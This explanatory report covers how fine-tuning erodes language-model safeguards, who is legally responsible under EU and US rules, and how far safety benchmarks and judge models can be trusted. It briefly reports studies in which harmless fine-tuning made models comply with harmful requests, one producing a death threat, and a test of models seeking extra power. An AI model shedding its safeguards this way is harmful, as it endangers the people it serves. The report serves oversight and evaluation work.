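On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that builds on its work with Microsoft, alongside Nemotron 4, its next family of open models. *助力AI管控* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the contents as common risk definitions, evaluation methods and further training aimed at particular weaknesses. Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, personal data, checks on the model's use of other software, content safety and tracing a model's origins. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is developing monitors with NVIDIA that are meant to detect harmful intent in a model's activations.

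Companies are meant to evaluate a model, train it further to reduce the risks they find, and evaluate it again. They can then deploy the result through NIM, NVIDIA's packaging for running models, so the tools also lead customers towards its products.

Most adapted models do not seem to get the second evaluation. NVIDIA presents it as a way to confirm that safety training has worked, but the clinic could run the same evaluations before and after training on patient messages. The clinic would still need its own clinical questions, and the tools would not stop it from launching a model that had done badly.

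## Who is legally responsible for a model after it has been adapted?

An organisation that adapts a model is usually legally responsible for how it uses the result, but few laws require it to test the model again. In the EU, the duty to test depends mainly on the model's purpose. A bank will have to test a model it adapts to score loan applicants, but probably not one it adapts to write letters. US rules are more uneven. The most detailed ones apply to medical devices, and in 2026 the federal banking regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on models.

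### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from an AI system, the product built around a model. Llama-3.1-8B is a model, and the clinic's drafting tool is a system. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that uses a system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

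The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the resulting model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they become the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the fine-tuning used more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

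For a typical large language model, the guidelines estimate compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. Suppose the clinic starts with a model that has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its 15,000 messages and replies would come to about 10 million tokens over two passes if each pair averaged 330.

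| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The clinic's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The threshold for becoming the model's provider is 500,000 times the compute the clinic uses. The number of weights is the same in both runs and cancels out, so the clinic would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. With LoRA, the clinic would use even less compute, because the software skips some of the calculations for the frozen weights.

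A modifier who can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The clinic's compute would still be about 70,000 times below the lower threshold.

A model's safety can change with much less training than this. Guo and colleagues badly weakened Llama-3.1-8B's safeguards with five passes over just 100 harmless examples. If those examples averaged 100 tokens each, the training took about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one hundred-millionth of the one-third threshold for a model of this size.

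### Why the Commission measures compute

The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply, and it considers compute reasonably easy to estimate. The estimate combines the model's size and the amount of training data, and it need only be accurate to within 30 percent. The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and may change its approach later.

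The Commission set the line high partly because EU product law treats a product as new only after important changes, and it did not want every fine-tune to create a new provider. A run above the line would probably also use enough new data to justify fresh copyright and transparency duties. If the starting model has systemic risk, the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large run would change that risk. The Commission made the line relative because the same data takes more compute to train into a large model than a small one, so a fixed line would have been unfair between models.

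These are good reasons to test whether somebody has made a substantially new model, but they have little to do with safety drift. A small model that stops refusing harmful requests has not become more general or more capable, and it is too far behind the most advanced models to present systemic risk in the Act's sense. Even a perfect measure of generality, capability and systemic risk would therefore miss most of the changes that Guo and colleagues, among others, have found.

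The compute test is harder to defend for the most advanced models, because a short training run that weakened such a model's refusals could change its systemic risk. The guidelines partly allow for this, since the one-third threshold is only an indication and each case needs its own assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

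In January 2024, when the Act was nearly complete, Stanford HAI published a brief advising policymakers to concentrate on overseeing how organisations use models downstream. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to that advice than its compute test is.

### What a modifier above the line would owe

A modifier above the threshold would not necessarily have to test the model for safety. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. The documentation covers how the modifier tested the model and what it found, but the Act does not set a safety test for these models. A modifier that released the result under a free and open-source licence could be exempt from the documentation requirement.

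The duties are much heavier if the starting model has systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the law then presumes the new model does too. The modifier would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

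These rules can apply even if an organisation keeps a model in-house. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights.

When a fine-tuning service does the training, it is less clear who has modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A bank that sends its letters to OpenAI's service for training never holds the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier. The adapted model would then arguably remain part of OpenAI's original model, because the Commission treats later development by the provider as part of the same model's life. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout that life. On this reading, OpenAI would have a legal reason to test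 its customers' models, but the guidelines do not settle this.

### How Article 25 makes an adapter the provider of a high-risk system

The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including selecting job applicants, judging whether people are creditworthy and prioritising emergency patients. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the official text with the 2026 amendments, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

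- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The amount of compute used does not matter, so a LoRA run on a few hundred examples could qualify if it made a hiring tool less accurate for women.

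A company that builds a high-risk system around a downloaded model is that system's provider from the start, without needing Article 25 to make it one. A lender using something like the loan model that Seth and colleagues trained would be in this position. It would have to manage the risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. It would also have to test the system before use, against measures and thresholds set in advance.

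This is the nearest thing in EU law to a compulsory safety test after fine-tuning. But the lender chooses most of the measures and would usually judge the results itself. The Act doesn't specify a refusal rate or a comparison with the starting model. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessment body. A regulated product may also need an outside assessor under its own sector's rules.

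### Changes that are hard to classify

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies these rules to hypothetical cases. The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from light legal duties, but the cases show real ambiguities in the law.

In one case, a retailer buys a high-risk tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the tool to consider existing staff for promotion, adds performance and attendance records, and has the tool analyse candidates' videos. CERRE thinks these changes are probably a substantial modification unless they were foreseen in the original assessment.

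The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, but the tool's accuracy for different demographic groups may change. Much depends on what the vendor wrote in its original assessment. If it described routine retraining in advance, its customers may not need a new assessment. A narrower description leaves more of the work to them. Vendors therefore have some control over how much legal responsibility passes to the organisations that retrain their tools.

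A company can also become a provider without changing any weights. CERRE gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chat system to a prompt that ranks CVs. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds the company's position unclear if it instead gives every employee a general assistant and some HR staff use that assistant to compare candidates.

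Legal duties depend much more on what a model is used for than on how it was trained. A company that fine-tunes a model heavily to write product descriptions may have no duty to test it, while one that writes a single prompt for ranking CVs may have to test the whole system. This is defensible, because a biased hiring tool can do more damage than a bad product description. But it means that fine-tuning often triggers no legal duty, even when it removes safeguards the organisation was relying on.

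How a company describes its product can also determine its legal responsibilities. The newsletter datalawgy reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a provider could not avoid the high-risk rules merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If its examples or marketing promoted those uses, they would count as part of the product's intended purpose. The guidelines were still a draft when the newsletter described them.

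### What the original provider must hand over

When another company takes over as provider under Article 25, the original provider stops being responsible for that particular system but must still cooperate. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. An organisation that had adapted a hiring tool could use these to compare the tool before and after its changes.

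However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. If the vendor of a general chat system made such a statement and a customer still turned the system into a recruitment tool, the customer would be responsible for that tool and would have no right to the vendor's help.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the models and tools inside it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the model openly. This is awkward for open-weight models because the licence may be the only agreement between the two sides. Cooley notes that developers increasingly write their own licences, which may restrict commercial use or add obligations for anyone who fine-tunes the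 model. Such a licence is unlikely to commit the developer to helping with a lender's tests. Neglecting these duties to cooperate or agree terms can lead to a fine under a provision the EU added in 2026.

### What deployers owe

An organisation that uses a high-risk system as supplied remains a deployer. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* lists a deployer's main duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring how it works, keeping its logs and reporting risks and serious incidents. Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. These are mainly public bodies, private companies providing public services, lenders judging creditworthiness, and life and health insurers.

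Through these duties, a deployer could discover that a vendor's retraining had made a system worse, but only after people had started using it. A deployer does not have to repeat the vendor's tests after each update. If it retrains the system itself, it may stop being a deployer and take on the provider's duties.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the rules for high-risk systems do not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates that matter for adapted models are now:

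- 2 August 2027: providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply with the model rules.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules start for listed uses such as hiring and lending.
- 2 August 2028: they start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A lender that launches its loan model in November 2027 could keep using it under this exemption. If it fine-tuned the model again in 2028, it might lose the exemption and have to meet all the requirements. The lender could not be sure, because the amendments do not define when retraining counts as a significant design change.

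This could discourage useful work. A lender that found a safety problem might hesitate to fix it by retraining the model, because the retrained model could need a full conformity assessment that the faulty one did not. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Those guidelines would be a good place to address small corrective training runs.

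### A ban that can apply to lost safeguards

One new EU rule does depend on safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the supply of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as those that lack reasonable safeguards against such output when it is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The regulation names refusal training, data cleaning and filters among the possible safeguards.

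The ban has no compute threshold and applies whether or not the system is otherwise high-risk. Alam and colleagues found that the safeguards on image generators could fail after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. A company that adapted a generator to its house style and sold the result could therefore break the law without having trained on anything objectionable. The ban doesn't prescribe a test, but a company would need one to know whether its safeguards still worked.

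### Liability after someone is hurt

The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not who pays compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm but does not have to prove negligence.

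A firm that fine-tuned a model for a patient advice app could therefore be liable for an injury even if the AI Act never required it to test the model. Whether a short fine-tuning run is a substantial modification under the directive will depend partly on how it changes the product's risks. The possibility of a claim gives the firm a reason to test, and test records could help its defence, but this incentive is weaker than a compulsory check because many harms never lead to a claim.

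### Colorado and California

Colorado came close to requiring a new assessment after a system was modified. Its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, covered systems that influenced important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing. A company that deliberately changed such a system, creating a new and foreseeable risk of discrimination, would have counted as a developer. Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of such a change.

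The state never enforced this, and in May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and focuses on disclosure. Developers must give deployers technical documentation and tell them about material changes. Deployers must tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, explain unfavourable outcomes, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and obtain human review. A lender in Denver that fine-tunes its loan model will have to explain a refusal to the applicant, but this law will not require it to reassess the model.

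California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems that the public can use, and to anyone who substantially modifies such a system. Substantial modification explicitly includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The modifier must publish a summary of the training data on its website, but need not carry out or publish a safety test. The clinic's drafting tool would probably fall outside the law because only the clinic's nurses use it.

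California's other main AI law, SB 53, does deal with safety, but only for companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Compute used for fine-tuning counts towards this total. The clinic's fine-tuning run is about 200 million times too small to reach the threshold, so this law too is aimed at the developer of a starting model rather than the organisations that adapt it.

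### Banks and model risk

Banks had rules on changed models long before language models existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It described how banks should control the risk of faults in the models they rely on, such as those that estimate loan losses.

Under SR 11-7, a bank was expected to validate a model before use and again after a material change. The validators were supposed to be sufficiently independent of the model's developers and have the standing to challenge their choices. The bank kept an inventory of its models, documentation of how each one worked, the validation results and records of later monitoring. If it customised a vendor's model, it was supposed to document and justify the changes. Bank examiners could inspect these records.

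The inventory and the independent validation guard against approving a model only by name and letting its own engineer judge it. However, SR 11-7 was written for models that turn data into numerical estimates, so it fitted a credit-scoring model better than one that writes letters. It did not mention refusals or harmful text.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance with a revised version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It gives banks more freedom to match their checks to the importance of each model, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers validation, monitoring and independent challenge, but it excludes generative AI and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

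If a bank retrains a conventional statistical model for credit scoring, the guidance gives it a framework for deciding how to validate the new version. Because of the exclusion, the guidance does not apply when the bank fine-tunes a language model to write the explanation that goes to the customer, even though language models are harder to test. The agencies still expect banks to manage the risks of tools outside the guidance, and fair-lending law still applies to the credit decisions. Many large banks will probably choose to keep using their existing validation teams for language models, but a smaller bank could reasonably read the exclusion as permission to do less.

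### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the clearest procedure for retraining a model after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for a manufacturer that wanted to retrain its software every few months.

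Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again each time. FDA guidance from December 2024, which the agency updated in 2025, recommends that a plan for AI software contain:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
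- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new makes of scanner. The protocol would set out which scans the company must hold back for testing and how accurate the retrained model has to be. If the model was less accurate than required, the company would have to record the failure and could not release that version under the plan. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would need a new submission.

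The plan legally requires a changed model to pass tests before release. The FDA reviews the test method in advance, and the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results in quality records that the FDA can inspect. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it sees the result, which makes a poor score harder to excuse. The plan is voluntary, but a manufacturer without one may have to go back to the FDA for each significant change.

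The approach suits changes that a company can describe precisely and test against a known correct answer, as with a model that detects strokes on scans. It would be much harder to list in advance the ways a model that writes medical advice could go wrong after retraining.

A plan for one device can also fail to cover effects on others. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses software to predict how risky surgery will be for each patient. A second product uses that prediction to decide how readily to warn nurses that a patient is deteriorating. The first product's maker retrains it under an approved plan, which improves its accuracy. The second product now receives predictions unlike those its maker tested it with, and its warnings may get worse although nobody has changed it. CERRE presents this as a problem for EU law, but the US procedure also covers only one manufacturer's device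 at a time.

A clinic's adapted model may not count as a medical device. US law excludes software for administrative work and some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. A tool that drafts replies about appointments and opening hours would not need FDA review, but one that tells patients how to change their medication might. If the clinic fine-tuned an authorised device itself, it could not rely on the manufacturer's plan for modifying the device, which covers only the manufacturer's own changes.

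### Duties by actor, and the cases left out

| Actor | Trigger | Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier of a general-purpose model, EU | More than a third of the original compute | Document the change, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the new data | In force |
| The same, if the model has systemic risk | More than a third of the original compute | Also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and notify the Commission | In force |
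| Company that builds or substantially modifies a high-risk system, EU | High-risk purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance | Test, document and assess the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Original provider of the system, EU | Another company becomes the provider | Share documents, known failures and access for testing | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, EU | Using the system | Oversee, monitor, keep logs and report incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
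| Supplier of an image generator, EU | Foreseeable output of banned images | Have reasonable safeguards | In force |
| Deployer, Colorado | Automated technology influences an important decision | Give notice and explanations, offer human review | From January 2027 |
| Modifier of a public generative AI system, California | Fine-tuning that materially changes performance | Publish a summary of the training data | In force |
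| US bank | Material change to a conventional model | Validate in proportion to the risk | Guidance only; excludes generative AI |
| Device manufacturer, US | Change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Apply to the FDA, or test under an authorised plan | In force |

None of these rules would require the clinic to test its drafting model for lost refusals, as long as the drafts stay administrative and nurses remain in charge of them. The same is true of a bank that fine-tunes a language model to write letters, and of a shop that adapts one for customer support. General laws on negligence, privacy, discrimination and consumer protection still cover all three, but they are mostly used after something has gone wrong.

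The law also leaves a gap when people share adapted models. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open-weight language model on harmless medical text and uploads it publicly. The firm's training run is far too small to make it the provider of a new model under the EU's guidelines. The high-risk rules do not apply to the firm either if it offers only the weights and has not built or promoted a system for a high-risk use. The original developer is not responsible for an unrelated firm's changes. A hospital that builds a high-risk system on the uploaded model will have to test that system once the rules take effect, but a clinic that uses the model for routine messages won't, and neither can assume the firm tested the model first.

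## How far can safety tests of an adapted model be trusted?

A clinic or bank that tests its own adapted model will probably notice a large loss of safeguards. Small changes are much harder to measure, because the score also depends on chance, the choice of test requests and the judge model. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style of answering so much that the judge makes different mistakes before and after, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

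### How a test produces a score

Testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, a judge model labels each answer, and the share labelled unsafe is the failure rate. On SORRY-Bench, 22 unsafe answers out of 440 make a failure rate of 5 percent. The answers depend on the model's weights and on settings such as the system prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Changing the settings, the list or the judge can change the failure rate even when the weights stay the same.

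### Luck in training and answering

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a score can vary by chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73 percent of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests after four passes through Dolly with one seed and 82 percent with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

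Chance also affects the answers. When the researchers repeated the test on the same saved model at a temperature of 0.7, the scores differed, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Asked for insults about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama scolded the user in one run and produced racist remarks in another. The Llama models were somewhat more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while temperature made no clear difference to the Mistral models.

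Fine-tuning weakened the models' safety despite these swings. For both open models and both datasets, the harmful share rose well above the starting model's in all five runs, so luck doesn't explain the rise, though it may explain a nine-point gap between two adapted models. Training Llama on the same questions paired with its own answers did far less damage, so most of the loss came from the new content rather than the training process itself.

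Fraser and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller experiment on GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned versions complied with fewer harmful requests on average than the starting model, though their scores varied a lot. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or afterwards. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers are, and some of the fine-tuned versions' answers were nastier than any the researchers saw from the starting model, including a death threat about voting.

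Partway through the tests, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test requests. They dropped ten requests and continued. Another organisation testing a hosted model could also have its account flagged.

### Errors by the judge model

Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench. One judge model then scored these answers 12 times, each time with differently worded instructions but the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. The wording mattered most for requests involving copyright and not at all for harassment. No human labelled the answers, so the experiment can't show which wording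 produced the most accurate scores.

Using the same instructions for both models in a comparison helps, but the size of the measured gap can still depend on the wording. In Zhang's results, DeepSeek V3 was less safe than GPT-4.1 under every wording, with a gap of about 10 points under one and 32 under another.

Judges are also better at some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. This is a problem for a bank, whose model is most likely to fail where the judge is weakest. Fine-tuning also often changes the formatting and phrasing of answers, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that small changes of this kind could change judges' verdicts. It found no judge configuration that was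 reliable throughout.

Two judges may also measure different things. SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model complied, while others check whether the answer is harmful. When a test by Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one Llama model produced a tame remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared four large Chinese models and found that refusal rates alone did not explain which ones gave fewer unsafe answers.

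### Adapted models that answer in one letter

Some adapted models stop giving answers that a judge can sensibly score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 safety requests. Two of the datasets taught the models to reply with a single letter or with "True" or "False", and some models then answered harmful requests the same way. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, one adapted model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard, the filter model that served as judge, labelled the reply unsafe.

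Such errors can account for most of a score. After Qwen3-8B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy on them rose from 86.4 to 91.0 percent, while its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent. The researchers found that Llama Guard often labelled incoherent answers as harmful. They recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text, because high values suggest the answers no longer make sense.

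Even after correcting for this, a low harm score would be little evidence that the model is safe in use. If the clinic trained a model to sort messages by urgency, its dangerous mistakes would be wrong one-word labels, which a test made of open-ended requests would miss. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety requests in the format the model was trained to answer.

Even when answers were coherent, the safety result depended on the test. After fine-tuning on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of requests, BeaverTails-Intent, even though the same judge scored both. For the smallest Llama model, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated harmful often fell as training went on, while the compliance rate measured by SORRY-Bench's judge rose.

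Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety generally worsened in the first two passes through the data and then recovered, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that it kept worsening or levelled off. The two papers share three authors, but the later experiments used a learning rate ten times higher and a different main judge, so an engineer can't tell from these results whether extra passes would help.

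### How one model can score 79.5 and 22.1 percent

The widest gap between two tests comes from the SafeTune experiments, in which Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data. The resulting model refused 79.5 percent of HarmBench's requests (318 of 400) but only 22.1 percent of AdvBench's (about 115 of 520), a difference too large for chance to explain.

The two tests contain different requests and score answers differently, so the same answer can get opposite scores that are both correct by the tests' own rules. For HarmBench, a trained judge model reads each answer. For AdvBench, a simple program checks whether the answer opens with a stock refusal phrase. If the medical model answers a dangerous request with "Please see a doctor in person about this," a judge looking for harmful help would find none and count a refusal. The program would count the answer as compliance because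 it doesn't open with a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

Seth and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the scoring probably accounts for part of it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a similar text-matching program missed most soft refusals, which decline without a stock phrase, and most unsafe answers. Such programs can therefore understate or overstate a model's safety.

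Scoring probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the smaller Llama that the same researchers trained on patient consultations had the opposite pattern, refusing a much larger share of AdvBench's requests than of HarmBench's. The larger medical model refused 56.5 percent of requests across all seven tests, but that average doesn't reflect its result on either HarmBench or AdvBench. To find out whether the model had lost its safeguards, somebody would have to read the answers that the program counted as compliance.

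### Whether a judge's mistakes cancel out

An organisation may care less about the exact failure rate than about the change since fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that comparing the model before and after largely avoids the problem of a flawed judge, provided the judge's biases are the same both times. A little algebra shows when this works. If the true failure rate is t, and the judge misses a share m of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

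measured rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If the true rate of unsafe answers rises from 5 to 10 percent, the measured rate rises from 9.25 to 13.5 percent. Both measured rates are too high, but the change of 4.25 points is close to the true change of 5. If the true rate instead stays at 5 percent, but the adapted model's new style makes the judge wrongly flag 10 percent of safe answers, the measured rate rises from 9.25 to 14 percent even though the model has not become less safe.

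*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) reports signs of this in a real model. The researchers trained Tiny Aya Global, an open-weight model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They sent it 291 harmful requests in each language and scored the answers with Qwen3Guard, a filter model. Averaged over three seeds, the share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent. They detected no change in English. The Korean results worsened by about as much when they removed all the Korean training data, so testing only in the training languages could miss a loss of safety in another language.

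Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with Qwen3Guard's 14.1 for the same run. The change was real, but the filter overstated it. After fine-tuning, the filter also flagged 11.1 percent of Korean answers to harmless requests, up from 5.6 percent. If the new style of answering caused that whole increase, the original rise of 12.7 points would shrink to 7.2. This correction is rough, because the harmless requests were meant to look dangerous and nobody read the answers to them.

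Human readers are not a perfect standard either. One author, also reading blind, found no rise. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, that author marked 83 of 150 answers from the starting model as unsafe, while another reader, given half of the same requests, marked 9 of 75.

### Safety loss or general damage

A model might give more unsafe answers after fine-tuning only because it has become worse at everything. Tiny Aya's score for ordinary instructions fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale of 1 to 7, so Nikkumbh and colleagues ran several experiments to separate a loss of safety from a general decline in ability.

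The researchers changed the weights at random by the same amount as the fine-tuning had. The Korean flagged rate barely moved, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the loss. But the random changes didn't lower the task score either, so this experiment can't rule out general damage. In another test, they applied only a quarter of the fine-tuning update. The flagged rate rose by 4.0 points with no detectable fall in the task score, though the rise was no longer statistically clear after they subtracted the increase on harmless requests.

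Their best evidence came from training the model to summarise news. Its summaries became more like human-written ones, partly because they became shorter, but the Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.5 points. A change in style is a less likely explanation this time, because the filter flagged no more harmless Korean requests than before. The model's general score fell again, so damage may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause because the model had improved at its task.

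### How many requests a test needs

Even a perfect judge would leave uncertainty, because a test contains only a sample of the harmful requests people might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a failure rate p on n unrelated requests:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. For a failure rate of 5 percent on 440 requests, the interval is about 3 to 7 percent.

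The formula gives an error of zero when a model makes no mistakes, so a direct calculation works better in that case. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would pass all 300 requests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A perfect result on 300 requests is thus compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 requests. The limits for individual subjects are much looser. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category, and passing all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

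Comparing two models takes more requests. Suppose the clinic wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ = 5 percent to p₂ = 10 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If it tests each model on a separate, independent set, the number of requests per model is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 7.5 percent. The answer is about 435, almost the whole of SORRY-Bench. Published comparisons often fall short of this kind of standard. When *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for model tests, re-analysed one public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

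Sending the same requests to both models usually reduces the number needed, because the models tend to find the same requests difficult. An invented example shows the saving:

| | Adapted model passes | Adapted model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model passes | 89% | 6% |
| Starting model fails | 1% | 4% |

If the failure rates are still 5 and 10 percent but the models differ on only 7 percent of requests, about 220 requests would be enough. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the models would differ on 14 percent of requests, and the reduction in requests needed would disappear.

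Rewording the same request adds less information than it seems to. Kaplan's test of whether a model seeks extra power or resources has 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions worded six ways each, so Kaplan treats only the 30 questions as independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions.

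Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier, since this changes the behaviour under test. Collecting several answers to each request is better. But none of these formulas accounts for a judge's errors or random variation between training runs, so the nine-point gap that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds would remain a risk even if the clinic had thousands of requests. Kaplan recommends testing an unchanged model twice to see how much its scores can differ.

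### What one score can establish

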